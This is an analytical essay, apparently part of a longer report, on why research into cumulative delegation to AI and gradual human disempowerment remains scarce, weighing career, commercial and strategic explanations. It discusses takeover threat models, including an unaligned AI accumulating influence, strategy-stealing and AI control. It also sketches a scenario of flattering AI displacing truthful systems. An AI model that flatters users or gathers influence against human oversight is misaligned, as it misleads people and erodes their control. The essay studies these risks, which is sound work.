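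The evidence on how interdisciplinary work affects careers seems mixed. *Interdisciplinary researchers attain better performance in funding* (Sun, Livan and colleagues, 2021) used records of 44,419 British grants to compare researchers who had won money from several research councils with similar researchers who had won it from only one. Those funded by several councils published about as many papers but received fewer citations. In a further comparison of 709 pairs matched on their records from 2006 to 2010, the researchers funded by several councils won more and larger grants from 2011 to 2018.

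*Slow convergence* (Berkes, Marion et al., 2024) ranked 154,021 people with biomedical PhDs by how interdisciplinary their work was around the time of the dissertation. Half of the top 1% had stopped publishing within about eight years, whereas more than half of the moderately interdisciplinary researchers were still publishing after 20 years. More interdisciplinary papers were less likely to end up with very few citations, so a lack of citations doesn't explain why the most interdisciplinary researchers stopped sooner.

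Both results can be true if mixing disciplines benefits those who get through the early years. Sun and colleagues compared only researchers who had already won grants, and their data contain no rejected proposals. Berkes and colleagues could see who dropped out, though some of those people may have left for good jobs in industry.

The amount of time spent on interdisciplinary work matters too. *How journal rankings can suppress interdisciplinary research* (2011) describes a similar pattern in Britain's 1996 assessment of university research, where people who spent 30–40% of their time on interdisciplinary work scored highest and those who spent more scored lower. A senior professor could probably join the agency study as a sideline without much risk, but three people at the start of their careers would be taking a serious one.

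### Whether the penalty is large enough

These penalties look too small to explain the scarcity by themselves. The Australian curve implies that the most mixed projects have a 28% lower chance of funding. If peer review and promotion each removed another 28%, a much larger penalty than the evidence on journals supports, about 37% of the work would get through all three. Without the penalties, the 10 to 25 FTEs on the nearest agendas would rise to between 27 and 68, still a small part of a field of 600.

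The calculation could understate the problem, because it counts only people who try. A student whose advisers all say the subject is bad for a career will never submit a proposal, so the Australian data can't include that student. But climate research also needs physics, economics and political science, and it has grown into a very large field. Many AI safety researchers also work at nonprofits and companies, where academic departments don't decide their promotions. Research on cumulative delegation is scarce at those organisations too, which suggests that the disciplines aren't the main obstacle.

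### Exceptions, or the start of a field

*Gradual Disempowerment* ranges across several disciplines, and even *Why do we need social singularity?*, which criticises the hypothesis, counts this breadth as a main contribution of such scenarios. ICML accepted the conference version, *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), but through a special track for position papers. ICML told reviewers on that track to look for a compelling position that deserved more exposure, whether or not they agreed with it. New research without a position to defend had to go to the main track, which emphasises novel results. The acceptance therefore shows that machine-learning reviewers will consider the argument, but the agency study would face the main track's reviewers.

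Conferences may consider more arguments of this kind in future. ICML kept the track in 2026, and the one NeurIPS opened in 2025 drew 657 submissions.

Hadfield and Koh's chapter combines disciplines more closely. Hadfield works in a computer science department and a school of government, Koh works in an economics department, and they wrote the chapter for a National Bureau of Economic Research handbook. They mostly pose questions, and their stated goal is to get others to do the research. *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025) also applies economics to AI, by considering how to design markets where AI agents trade with one another so that these markets benefit people in the long term.

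A few research groups routinely mix disciplines, including Kulveit's Alignment of Complex Systems Research Group (ACS) and Forethought, a nonprofit that studies how society might handle advanced AI. Such groups can hire people to work on a particular problem, which university departments seldom do. But they are small, and a young researcher who leaves one may still have to apply to a department that wants an economist or a computer scientist.

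Newer papers share the subject more than they share methods. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) cites Kulveit and colleagues alongside labour economics and a sociological review of how organisations learn. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* cites them alongside *Poor Economics*, a book about global poverty, but its own contribution is a piece of formal AI theory. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) is formal too. It models a person who takes advice from an AI system, and defines that person's disempowerment at time $t$ as

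$$\text{Dis}_t = V^{\text{alone}} - \mathbb{E}[V_t]$$

where $V^{\text{alone}}$ is how well the person could have done without the adviser and $\mathbb{E}[V_t]$ is how well they can expect to do after dealing with it, both judged by the goals they started with. If the values are 70 and 55, the person has lost 15. The definition is admirably exact, but it covers one person, and the paper leaves for later the case in which the adviser changes what the person wants. A political scientist would probably have started there, since governments and advertisers have always tried to change what people want.

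So far this is a shared topic, and it could become a field. A field would also have reviewers who could judge all of the agency study, and jobs for the people who carried it out.

### A test for mixed teams

A funder could test the view by paying for about ten mixed teams and watching how the separate disciplines responded to their results. The agency team would submit to the main track of a machine-learning conference, an economics journal and a political science journal, and its main finding in each paper would be the amount of work the agency could take back. Interdisciplinary journals would be a weaker test, because Xiang and colleagues found no penalty there. Publication alone wouldn't be enough. Economists would also have to use the measure in their own studies, and machine-learning researchers would have to try to build systems that did better on it.

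If most of the teams did careful work and all three disciplines still rejected it, the view would have strong support. A few rejections would prove little, since leading journals and conferences reject most submissions. If the disciplines accepted the work, lack of funding was probably the main obstacle. The teams might also still disagree after two years about what the agency could do without its AI systems. The lack of an agreed measure would then be a bigger problem than the division between disciplines.

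## The view that developers profit from delegation and so do not study it

AI developers have the money, models and staff to study cumulative delegation, and they don't need a university department's approval. On this view, they leave the subject alone because they earn more as customers hand over more decisions. This doesn't require bad faith, since a research manager with the budget for one project will usually pick the one that helps to sell the product.

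### What the research would do to sales

Suppose a developer sells the agency with the 5% rule a separate system for each of its thirty changes, at $100,000 a year each, and so earns $3 million a year. A study that makes the systems more accurate helps the developer sell all thirty. But if a study led the agency to keep at least 75% of its original decisions, sales would end after the fifth system, and the developer would earn $500,000 a year.

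The developer also gains if the agency can't take its work back. As long as trained staff can do one system's job for $150,000 a year, the developer can't charge much more than that. Once those staff have left and replacing them would cost $400,000 a year, the developer can raise its price. Research on how to keep staff practiced in the work would therefore weaken the developer's position in negotiations with the agency.

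Much ordinary safety research has no such drawback. A bank won't buy a chatbot that insults people, so the developer has a good reason to fix it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) explains that companies have less reason to invest in safety when harms are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace. The agency's loss of influence would affect everyone who depends on the agency, might not show for years, and would be hard to trace because it would come from thirty systems that all worked properly.

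Developers may spend too little even on kinds of safety that the market rewards. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a developer that supplies a language model to competing firms, which build products on it. Competition generally pushes those firms to spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's profits, but the developer may spend too little because it isn't paid for the full benefit. Tsoy considers harms such as toxic output and misinformation. Loss of influence through delegation is presumably a harder case, since the firms building products have little reason to compete over it either.

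A developer that wanted to protect the agency couldn't do much alone, because if it refused to sell a sixth system, a rival would sell one instead. Casper and Mindermann note that, for similar reasons, addressing many risks to society as a whole requires coalitions of companies or countries. But this better explains why a developer wouldn't limit its own sales than why it wouldn't study the problem, since a study costs far less than turning customers away.

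### Customers have little reason to ask

Customers could change these incentives by asking for research on the total effects of delegation, but they also gain from each step. The head of an office, for example, gets shorter queues this year, and somebody else will probably be in charge if the agency finds in ten years that it can't reverse a policy.

Large companies rarely mention the problem in public. *Unmitigated?* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) searched 539 public documents from 200 of the world's largest listed companies for any statement that recognised one of 24 AI risks. The sample was the top 100 companies by market value and another 100 chosen at random from the next 900. Experts rated the same 24 risks in the Delphi study.

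Only four of the top 100 companies acknowledged loss of human agency, the category that includes handing key decisions to AI systems, while 41 acknowledged discrimination. All four were in the information sector, which includes software and telecommunications. None of the smaller companies in the sample acknowledged loss of agency, so Saeri and colleagues estimate that 0.4% of the top 1,000 did, with an upper limit of about 3%.

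Most of these companies count as customers here, since 96 of the top 100 use AI systems in their own operations or products. The Delphi experts had rated companies that deploy AI at about 4.2 out of 5 for their responsibility to address loss of agency. Even in the sectors that the experts considered extremely vulnerable to this loss, only 10% of the top 100 companies acknowledged it.

A company's silence about the risk in its annual report is weak evidence that it is doing nothing. It may keep its staff's skills in practice without reporting it, and a company that names the risk may do nothing about it. The sample also reveals little about the leading developers because it leaves out OpenAI and Anthropic, which were not listed on a stock market. It does suggest that few customers are publicly asking for research on the total effects of delegation.

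### Critch's forecasts

In 2020, the year *ARCHES* appeared, its co-author Critch scored ten areas of AI research for how neglected they were. He rated each area from 0 to 10 (most neglected) for 2015 and 2020, and forecast its score for 2030. He called the scores "entirely subjective". Six of the ten show how he expected attention to shift.

| Research area | What researchers do | 2015 | 2020 | 2030 forecast |
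| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Preference learning | Teach AI systems what people want | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| Multi-agent reinforcement learning | Train several systems together by trial and error | 5 | 4 | 0 |
| Robustness | Keep systems working when conditions change | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| Interpretability | Make systems' reasoning understandable to people | 8 | 6 | 2 |
| Side-effect minimisation | Stop systems causing unintended harm during a task | 6 | 5 | 4 |
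| Accountability | Make it possible to hold people and institutions responsible for what AI does | 8 | 7 | 5 |

Critch explained several of these forecasts by pointing to what companies need. Products must keep working in new conditions, so industry pays for robustness. Advertisers have always wanted to know what people prefer. Interpretability would attract companies because developers can build faster when they understand their systems.

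He expected side effects to stay neglected, especially harms to outsiders that several parties cause together. Courts find it easier to punish a harm when one party is clearly responsible, so companies feel less pressure over harms where responsibility is shared. Such a harm could arise if thirty suppliers each took over a small part of an agency's work.

Critch's forecasts for preference learning and interpretability look accurate in 2026, since both are among the largest areas of safety research. He also predicted that multi-agent reinforcement learning would become popular without becoming more "civic-minded". Few conference papers address multi-agent safety, which fits the second half of that prediction.

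Critch's accurate forecasts don't show that he identified the right cause. Interpretability research is useful to companies, but it is also convenient for anyone with a model and a dataset, so either profit or convenience could explain its growth. Fairness research is more informative because it evidently attracted researchers without being an obvious way to sell more. Critch lowered its neglect score from 7 in 2015 to 3 in 2020 and forecast 2 for 2030, and he regarded the research as a response to public and political pressure.

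He also argued that a lack of research can suit companies, because legislators seldom require something that looks technically impossible. If the necessary methods are ten years away instead of one, large companies can more easily claim, deliberately or not, that nobody could meet the requirement. A legislature that wanted to impose the 75% floor would face this problem today, because a developer could truthfully reply that there is no accepted way to count an agency's decisions.

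### What companies published

In *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) looked for similar patterns in safety papers published by Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI from January 2022 to July 2024. They found 80 papers through the companies' websites and a search for preprints with safety terms in the title, and put each into one of eleven categories. Sixty-nine were in four categories: human feedback, interpretability, robustness and tests for dangerous properties.

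Since companies don't publish all their research, Delaney and colleagues also judged what a company would gain from each kind of research. They considered the company's reputation, its dealings with regulators and the usefulness of its products.

| Category | Papers | Reputation | Regulation | Usefulness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Better human feedback | 31 | Fewer offensive replies | Fewer prohibited outputs | Much more helpful chatbots |
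| Interpretability | 19 | Helps to recruit technical staff | May help to meet rules on explaining decisions | Indirect but possibly large |
| AI control | 0 | Matters mainly to experts | No relevant rules found | Lets companies use models they don't fully trust |
| Multi-agent safety | 0 | Hard to tell whose system to blame | Hard to write rules without clear responsibility | Agents need to work well with other agents |

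Delaney and colleagues expected multi-agent safety to become more relevant as companies built more autonomous systems, but thought that uncertainty over who is to blame might remain a barrier. They named multi-agent safety as one of three categories that could progress slowly without outside support. Profit didn't explain everything they saw. For example, Anthropic wrote most of the interpretability papers, which they suggested might reflect the company's values and history.

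The count of zero for multi-agent safety was partly a result of how Delaney and colleagues searched. They missed Melting Pot, a set of tests for cooperation and similar behaviour among AI agents, which DeepMind had already published. DeepMind also had a team devoted to game theory and multi-agent research. More importantly for this question, Delaney and colleagues excluded research on the settings in which AI systems operate, so they would probably have left out a paper on cumulative delegation even if a company had written one.

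Their three tests still help show how weak the incentive is. A developer has little reputation to protect if nobody can trace an agency's decline to its product. No regulator appears to demand the research, and the findings wouldn't make the product more useful, whereas findings on multi-agent safety at least would.

Companies' priorities have changed since 2024. Delaney and colleagues found no papers on AI control, but thought that companies might take it up if outsiders showed that it was promising. By the end of 2025, Arb Research listed all three companies among those working on it. Companies can therefore move quickly into a research area they had left empty, even when the research does little to improve their products.

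Multi-agent safety has attracted company money too. In June 2026, Google DeepMind's *Investing in multi-agent AI safety research* (2026) announced a fund of up to $10 million with several partners. Independent and academic researchers could apply for up to $300,000 or $1 million, according to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *$10m Funding Call Launched with Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind, and ARIA*. At $200,000 per researcher per year, the whole fund would pay for 50 researcher-years, at least twice what the agendas nearest to cumulative delegation received in 2025. But the fund is for risks that arise when many AI agents interact, and an agency can lose its influence to thirty systems that never interact with each other.

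### The survey behind the 96% figure

In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) compared five companies with six American universities. They gathered 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025 and used a language model to pick out 1,178 on safety and reliability. They divided credit for each paper among its authors' institutions, so a company with two of four authors received half the credit.

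They also searched titles and abstracts for words connected with high-risk uses of AI, such as "hospital", "phishing" and "persuasive". About 4% of company papers matched, compared with 6% of university papers. After the adjustment for authorship, only six company papers dealt with AI's influence on behaviour, and none covered addiction or relationships with chatbots.

People often repeat a stronger version of this result. *We analyzed over 9,000 Generative AI Papers* (2025), the AI Disclosures Project's summary of the same research, reports that 96% of companies' safety work addresses only pre-release concerns. The survey doesn't support that figure, because the 4% is a share of all the companies' papers on generative AI, many of which have nothing to do with safety. The remaining 96% therefore isn't a share of safety work.

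Strauss and colleagues give the percentage of papers in each high-risk area that also counted as safety research, which allows a rough correction. Applying these percentages to the companies' papers gives about 32 safety papers on high-risk uses, or 13% of the companies' roughly 244 safety papers. That would leave 87% outside these areas. The percentages cover companies and universities together, so the true figure for companies could differ somewhat.

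Some of the work in the 87% covers systems after release. The survey's keyword search would miss a study of how people use a finished product if the abstract lacked the right words. When Strauss and colleagues had AI models review the papers on testing and evaluation, the models judged that about 15–35% dealt substantively with systems in use. The survey found that companies published little on several harms that had already led to lawsuits, but its keywords don't include delegation or loss of skill, so it can't show how much they published on those.

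In *Brainrot*, Chalkidis and Søgaard (2026) looked for research on loss of skill among about 18,000 papers from the main AI conferences in 2025. They found ten papers on harms to thinking or mental health, none of them about people losing skills through reliance on AI. They also searched the technical documents of seven model families, including GPT, Gemini and Claude, and found that developers gave these harms much less attention than hate speech, weapons or false information. A keyword search of abstracts will miss some papers, but it would have to miss a great many to change the finding that research on these harms is scarce.

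Skill loss partly determines whether staff could take their work back, though it isn't the same as cumulative delegation. Chalkidis and Søgaard suggest five reasons for the neglect: companies put legal requirements first, they favour work that makes products more attractive, some harms are easier to see than others, researchers prefer problems on which they can make quick progress, and academics follow industry's lead. Only some of these reasons concern profit, and Chalkidis and Søgaard say the list rests heavily on their own perception.

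### Who holds the usage records

Developers can discourage this research without opposing it, because they hold many of the records outsiders would need. They can see what customers ask, how the systems respond and where things go wrong. Strauss and colleagues point out that independent researchers have to rely on incident reports, limited collections of old conversations and their own tests of public products.

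A researcher studying delegation at the agency would want records of which offices use each system, for which tasks, and how often officials change the results, and these records would have to cover several years. Some of this information belongs to the agency, which could log its own use and share it. The agency also knows better than any developer how many trained staff it still has. A developer therefore can't prevent a study of a single customer that agrees to be studied.

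Developers, however, can see totals across customers that individual customers cannot. If 40 agencies that rely on one another for spare staff have all bought from the same developer, each agency knows only about its own contract, but the developer can see that one failure would affect all of them at once.

The tools that developers use to study their customers can also miss the relevant customers. In 2025, Strauss and colleagues noted that Clio, Anthropic's privacy-preserving tool for analysing conversations, covered people who used the company's app but not businesses that connected its models to their own software. Clio would therefore not cover a ministry that built a model into its case system.

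Companies have a legal reason to keep such records private, since the records might reveal bias, leaks of personal data or manipulation. They also have good reason to protect the customers' secrets in them. A hospital, for example, wouldn't want outsiders to read its staff's questions about patients. Researchers might negotiate access that protects both the companies and their customers, but at present the companies decide what to share.

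Developers also decide which of their findings to publish. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research*, the economist Tom Cunningham left OpenAI in September 2025 after writing that his team was torn between serious research and acting as the company's "de facto advocacy arm". Four people told WIRED that the company had become reluctant to publish findings on AI's economic harms. OpenAI replied that it had only widened the team's scope, according to beSpacific's *OpenAI Staffer Quits, Alleging Company’s Economic Research Is Drifting Into AI Advocacy*.

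This account is more direct evidence for the incentive view than any count of papers, because it concerns a decision inside a company. But it is disputed, comes from anonymous sources, and concerns the economy in general. If it is accurate, companies could have already done research that does not appear in publications.

### Delegation research by developers

Developers do study delegation. For example, three Google DeepMind researchers published *Intelligent AI Delegation* in February 2026. The paper describes how a person or an AI agent could divide a large job into parts, invite bids from other agents, choose among them, monitor the work and check the result before paying.

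Most of the research on delegation would make delegation work better. For example, *Intelligent AI Delegation* recommends stricter controls for tasks that are hard to reverse. A task is reversible if someone can undo its effects, such as drafting an email that nobody has sent. An agency could delegate 6,000 reversible tasks a month and still be unable to resume the work itself, because its staff might be able to undo a decision without being able to make it.

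In a few pages, the researchers go further and worry that people who handle only rare emergencies will lack the experience to handle them well, and that junior staff will never develop good judgement if AI takes over the simple tasks they would learn from. They suggest that a system should sometimes give people work that an AI agent could do, even though this is less efficient, and should choose tasks that stretch junior staff.

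Researchers at a large developer have publicly recommended that customers delegate less than they could, which counts against the strongest version of the incentive view. But they don't specify how much less. If an office with 20 officials and 1,000 cases a month sends 5% of them to people, each official gets two or three cases a month. That may be enough practice for parking permits but far too little for child protection. The paper proposes no experiment to find out, and no measure of how much work the office has delegated in total.

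Developers also release studies of how people use their products. *Who's in Charge?* used Anthropic's own records and reported cases unflattering to the product. A company that cared only about sales would have had little reason to allow such a study. However, the study didn't cover what organisations had delegated to AI.

Anthropic has come closest to publishing a running total, with its figures for the share of its own research and development that AI agents lead. The company measured this voluntarily. However, the figures cover only Anthropic's own staff, and publishing them also advertises what its product can do. None of these publications includes a comparable figure for customers with a test of whether they could take the work back, which would be much stronger evidence against the incentive view.

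### Universities as a test

If profit were the main obstacle, universities, which don't sell delegation, should publish much more on the subject than companies do. The surveys show at most a small difference. Universities devoted 6% of their generative AI papers, and companies 4%, to the high-risk uses that Strauss and colleagues searched for. If companies had matched the universities' rate, they would have added about 26 papers in five years to the 284 that the two groups produced together.

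That comparison covers neighbouring subjects, since the search terms didn't include delegation. Loss of skill is closer to delegation, and Chalkidis and Søgaard found no papers on it at the main conferences, where both academics and companies publish. Companies' incentives therefore can't be the only cause.

A defender of the view could answer that industry also influences universities by hiring their researchers, paying for much of the computing power and building the models that academics study. *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 90% of notable AI models came from industry by 2024, and it attributes companies' concentration on pre-release research to the profit motive. Chalkidis and Søgaard describe academics as followers who test and improve what companies have made.

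This influence is probably real, but it has limits. A political scientist doesn't need a developer's computing power to find out whether an agency can still change its own rules. Even within machine learning, academics work on subjects that companies neglect. Strauss and colleagues found that research on ethics and bias came overwhelmingly from universities, although it can embarrass the companies whose models the academics test.

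Bias researchers had advantages unrelated to who paid them. Laws against discrimination already existed, so their results mattered to courts and regulators. They could also give a model the same job application under two different names and count how often its answer changed. Researchers who study an agency's loss of influence have no equivalent law and no comparably quick test, whether they work for a university or for the company that sold the agency its software.

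## The view that the scarcity is justified

The explanations so far treat the scarcity as a failure, but some researchers know the argument of *Gradual Disempowerment* and still think they are right to work on something else. 80,000 Hours thinks some people should study the problem, but it also lists reasons to doubt that it is pressing, any one of which would give a researcher who accepts it grounds for choosing another project. Advanced AI may help people solve the problem, provided they avoid the other dangers of AI first. Systems that aren't scheming against people may be very unlikely to cause an existential catastrophe, meaning one that kills everyone or permanently ruins humanity's prospects. There may be no good solutions. A future in which people have little influence might also be good, or nearly as good as the alternatives.

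### Aligning single systems first

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, defended alignment work in comments on Critch's *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety* (2020), the post that contains the neglect scores. Critch had written there that contributions to alignment are generally unhelpful to humanity's survival. Christiano replied that AI systems may end up pursuing things nobody wants, which could be very bad if they were much more competent than people. He argued that developers are less likely to let this happen if they can control what their systems try to do.

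Christiano also thought that single/single alignment would lead to the multi/multi case through existing institutions. People already know how to form firms and governments, which could use aligned AI much as a person does. AI systems that each represent one person could also take part in markets and democracies. Critch feared that society would become too complicated for people to follow. Christiano saw this as a reason to build AI that helps people understand society and intervene in it, which is again a single/single problem.

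Christiano agreed that institutions would have to improve, and he ranked this work among the most important things anyone could do. But he expected it would "most likely not look like AI research", and he didn't think computer scientists were the best people to do it.

Critch answered that giving everyone a loyal AI system doesn't automatically make society healthier. Suppose 10,000 residents each have an assistant that objects to every unfavourable decision by the agency with the 5% rule. Each resident is better represented, but the agency now receives so many objections that it buys another AI system to read them, and its officials decide even less. Critch wanted developers to build systems that fit into society from the start, so that outsiders can see how they work and whether they are fair. He thought an existential disaster would most likely come from problems other than a system's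 misalignment with its users or creators.

Another commenter, Sammy Martin, thought it was too early to say that technical research would add nothing to ordinary institutional reform. He suggested that experiments with AI agents might reveal a harmful form of coordination that a particular regulation could prevent. Christiano agreed that ruling this out would be premature and said he wasn't asking people to put all their hopes on alignment. His comments justify putting alignment first, but not leaving other research almost entirely undone.

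### The strategy-stealing assumption

A year earlier, in *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019), Christiano had described an assumption that supports his optimism. Under this assumption, for any strategy an unaligned AI could use to gain influence over the long-run future, a similarly sized group of people could use an analogous one to gain about as much flexible influence, which they can decide later how to use.

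Suppose an AI system with its own aims owns one factory and people own 99. The AI reinvests everything it earns and has four factories ten years later. If the people have aligned AI systems of equal ability, they can tell those systems to do the same and will then have 396 factories, still 99% of the total. The AI's plan gives it no advantage because everyone else can copy it.

Cumulative delegation can happen without an AI that has its own aims, but similar reasoning may apply. Suppose one firm lets its AI systems do whatever makes it stronger, while a rival insists that people stay in charge. Those who fear gradual disempowerment expect the first firm to win. Sceptics reply that the rival can copy it almost completely. The rival's owners can let AI make every business decision and keep only the final say over what happens to the profits, which puts the firm at very little disadvantage.

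Christiano listed eleven ways the assumption could fail, and concluded that it "isn't really true" but is a good enough approximation. He worried most about failure to align AI. Several of the other failures could happen even if alignment succeeds. For example, people may be easy to manipulate, and might have to cut themselves off from one another to be safe. People also care about things other than long-run influence. If they put only a tenth of their resources into competing for it while the AI puts in everything, their share falls from 99% to about 91%.

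Christiano regarded this last kind of loss as a one-time advantage for the AI, and suggested that a majority could recover it, for example by taxing savers. The loss would be much more serious if it recurred every year. For example, the AI's holdings might grow by 10% a year and people's by only 7%, because people spend the difference on their own comfort or on keeping humans involved in decisions.

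| Years | People's share |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | 99% |
| 50 | 96% |
| 100 | 86% |
| 150 | 61% |
| 200 | 28% |

Keeping an agency's staff practised takes effort every year, whereas a firm that spends an extra month making its AI safe does so only once. Sceptics can avoid the yearly effort by reserving only the final say for people, but people's influence then depends on whether they can still exercise that authority.

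Wei Dai, who discussed the post with Christiano, doubted that people could copy a strategy too subtle for them to understand. An AI system that deferred to its user's mistakes would lose to one that didn't. Christiano had in mind a system with the broader instruction to acquire influence for its users and leave them in control of it. Such a system would make nearly all the decisions itself. He thought there was a good chance that machines would make most decisions within 60 years, so his optimism doesn't depend on people delegating less.

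He also considered institutions that pursue their own agendas, such as a society organised around short-term metrics. He worried less about these because a company mostly uses its influence to pay wages and dividends. This argument is weaker if companies stop needing workers, because the wages would disappear and only the owners would still benefit.

### Whether owners and leaders would lose control

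Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, agrees in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that people would stop earning wages, but points out that some would still own capital and could have AI invest it for them. He adds that governments could tax any income AI systems earned for themselves at more than 50%, and that people with money would also shape culture, because producers would make what those people wanted to buy. He describes the piece as very rough notes.

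Davidson finds it especially hard to see how the leaders of a few powerful states and AI companies could lose control. Truthful, superintelligent assistants would warn them, and the leaders would be few enough to reach an agreement. He accepts that everyone else might lose influence, but he calls this a concentration of power. He guesses that extreme concentration of power and a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI are each ten times as likely as all people losing power despite aligned AI.

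Kulveit replied that ownership is only as secure as the state that enforces it. His example was the British tax authority, which still collects revenue in the king's name. Centuries ago the king could spend that revenue and had a large say in what his officials collected, but now he has almost no say. Another participant objected that English kings lost their power through civil war, an execution and the overthrow of James II, which looks more like a violent takeover than a gradual, unnoticed loss. The example still shows that a person can keep a formal title after losing the power that went with it, but it is poor evidence that this happens quietly.

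A co-author of *Gradual Disempowerment* added that people who live on investments are more exposed than people who work, because they have no wage to fall back on and may go hungry if they lose their pensions. The co-author also said that most Americans and Canadians had no legal way to invest in the leading private AI companies, even with good advisers. Davidson answered that such rules would concentrate wealth among the people who could invest, without transferring it to AI.

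Much of this disagreement is about whose influence counts. If fifty people keep control of everything, humanity as a whole hasn't lost power to its machines. But a resident who can no longer contest a decision about her housing has lost her influence whether those people or the machines are in control, and research on how to preserve it would be useful to her in both cases.

Davidson also questions whether handing over decisions is bad. People are often selfish and incompetent, and he thinks refusing to hand control to a well-aligned AI could be a grave mistake. 80,000 Hours accepts that some futures in which AIs have control could look like a utopia, but worries that people might unintentionally hand control to systems with no conscious experience or to digital agents competing fiercely with each other. A researcher who thinks some handovers would be good still needs to know which ones people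 could reverse if they turned out badly.

### Whether people would defend their influence

Davidson expects people to respond as the problem emerges. An AI takeover or a coup might leave no time to react, so he wants researchers to prepare for them now. A gradual process would give people years to study it with the help of better AI, and they would have a strong personal reason to stop it. This is a serious argument for waiting, although it assumes that people will recognise the loss while they can still reverse it.

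*Memetic Capture* (2026) gives a reason to doubt that people will defend their influence. It describes culture as the source of the values people use to govern the economy and the state. If AI shapes culture, it may also change how much influence people think they should have, and they might give it up willingly. The paper cites social media algorithms as proof that this can happen across a whole society, but researchers still disagree about how much those algorithms have changed politics.

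Davidson himself wrote a scenario of this kind, in which customers prefer AI that flatters them, companies stop offering versions that tell unwelcome truths, and people treat warnings as attacks on their status. The few who want the truth control less than 1% of the world's wealth. He found the scenario more convincing than he had expected but still thought it unlikely, partly because the companies' own staff would want truthful AI.

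### The critique from social theory

Petr Jedlička, of the Czech Academy of Sciences, has made the most detailed case that people would resist. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, published in August 2026, he criticises Kulveit and colleagues and a similar scenario by Atoosa Kasirzadeh, in which many smaller harms from AI add up to a collapse. He thinks both accounts lean towards technological determinism, the idea that technology develops by its own logic and society merely adapts. In his reading, their feedback loops only make matters worse, and the public remains passive.

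Jedlička describes several social mechanisms that could change the outcome:

- **Interpretation**: people act on what they believe about AI, as when a rumour starts a run on a sound bank.
- **Mobilisation**: workers and citizens organise, while those whose livelihoods depend on AI organise to defend it.
- **Path dependence**: early choices become hard to undo, as with the width of railway tracks.
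- **Diverging regimes**: the United States, the European Union and China adopt AI at different speeds and under different rules.
- **Attachment and reactance**: some people grow fond of AI companions, while others resist whatever seems to restrict their freedom.

He expects these mechanisms to produce many possible futures. One is a "social singularity", his term for an abrupt change in society that people bring about because they expect a technological breakthrough. For example, people who expect powerful AI might be alarmed enough to prevent it, which would make their prediction false.

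His historical examples include the Luddites, English textile workers who broke machines in 1811–1812, and the farm labourers who destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s. He also cites the 2023 strike by American screenwriters, who demanded rules on the use of AI. He thinks skilled professionals may be better at organising than earlier workers. But he concedes that the machine-breakers' direct impact was often short-lived, and that a failed revolt can strengthen the existing order.

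The critique is right that *Gradual Disempowerment* says little about organised conflict. But it overstates its case in claiming that the paper considers only harmful feedback. Kulveit and colleagues do consider a state that steps in to protect people, and argue that this would weaken people's influence elsewhere. Jedlička offers his examples as illustrations and doesn't estimate how often resistance succeeds. He also allows that events could follow the gradual scenarios for a long time before any unrest. His argument makes a smooth decline seem less likely, but doesn't establish how the conflict would end.

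It also gives little support to researchers who want to ignore the problem. A prediction of lost influence can defeat itself only if somebody makes it and persuades others to believe it, because an agency's staff, for example, can't organise against a loss they haven't noticed.

*preconditions of gradual disempowerment* also challenges the hypothesis, questioning whether today's institutions serve people well enough for the framework's corrective feedback to work. If they don't, Kulveit and colleagues have overestimated how much influence people stand to lose, but people would also be less able to defend the influence they have.

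### Political remedies

If the remedies are political, machine-learning researchers may be the wrong people to look for them. Most of the measures that 80,000 Hours takes from Kulveit and colleagues are political, including stronger democratic processes. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) proposes a tax on tokens, the small pieces of text that language models process. A parliament could pass such a tax without waiting for an experiment on a model.

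The paper argues that governments should act before they lose their incentive to look after citizens, and compares the danger to the situation in countries that depend on oil. Its claim that most citizens of states such as Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty is exaggerated. Many of them are fairly well off but have little say in government, which is closer to the milder outcome Kulveit and colleagues describe.

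Political remedies can still depend on technical work. A legislature that wants to act before the incentive disappears needs a way to tell how far the process has gone. The list from Kulveit and colleagues also includes AI delegates that represent people's interests and remain competitive, and someone would have to build these. This justifies some technical research, though someone with the right skills might well achieve more by drafting the law.

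### Shell games and selective readers

Jan Kulveit's *Gradual Disempowerment, Shell Games and Flinches* (2025) describes how people responded to him over a year and a half of conversations. When he said that automation could take away people's economic power, they answered that the state would redistribute income. When he explained why such a state might care less about its citizens, they turned to culture and democracy. When he raised doubts about culture, they looked for an economic or political solution. He calls this a shell game because each answer moves the hard part of the problem to another part of society.

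Each answer is reasonable by itself. Kulveit objects that these systems would all weaken together, so relying on one to rescue another would strain the first even more. He noticed this habit especially among people who specialised in one of the systems. He also describes a "flinch", in which intelligent listeners follow the argument and then turn to a more familiar risk or a technical detail.

Alignment researchers often told Kulveit that future AI would solve the problem, and that if it couldn't, humanity was doomed anyway. He replied by asking whose AI it would be. A powerful company or government would probably have built it, and weaker AI would already have changed that institution's incentives and reduced its need for people. That AI might be perfectly aligned with the institution and still not represent the person asking it for advice.

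Christiano's comments partly fit the pattern, since he leaves institutional reform to people outside computer science. Passing a problem to a better-qualified field makes sense if that field takes it up, but Kulveit guessed that fewer than ten economists were taking this one seriously.

One reader of the essay argued that researchers see far more theories about AI and civilisation than they can study, most of them bad, so they quickly dismiss anything that looks complicated. The reader predicted that making the argument 50% better would hardly help, but that a recommendation from someone prestigious would. A defender replied that the paper's introduction took only ten minutes to read. The reader had spent 20 to 30 minutes on the paper and hadn't found it easy, despite knowing the authors.

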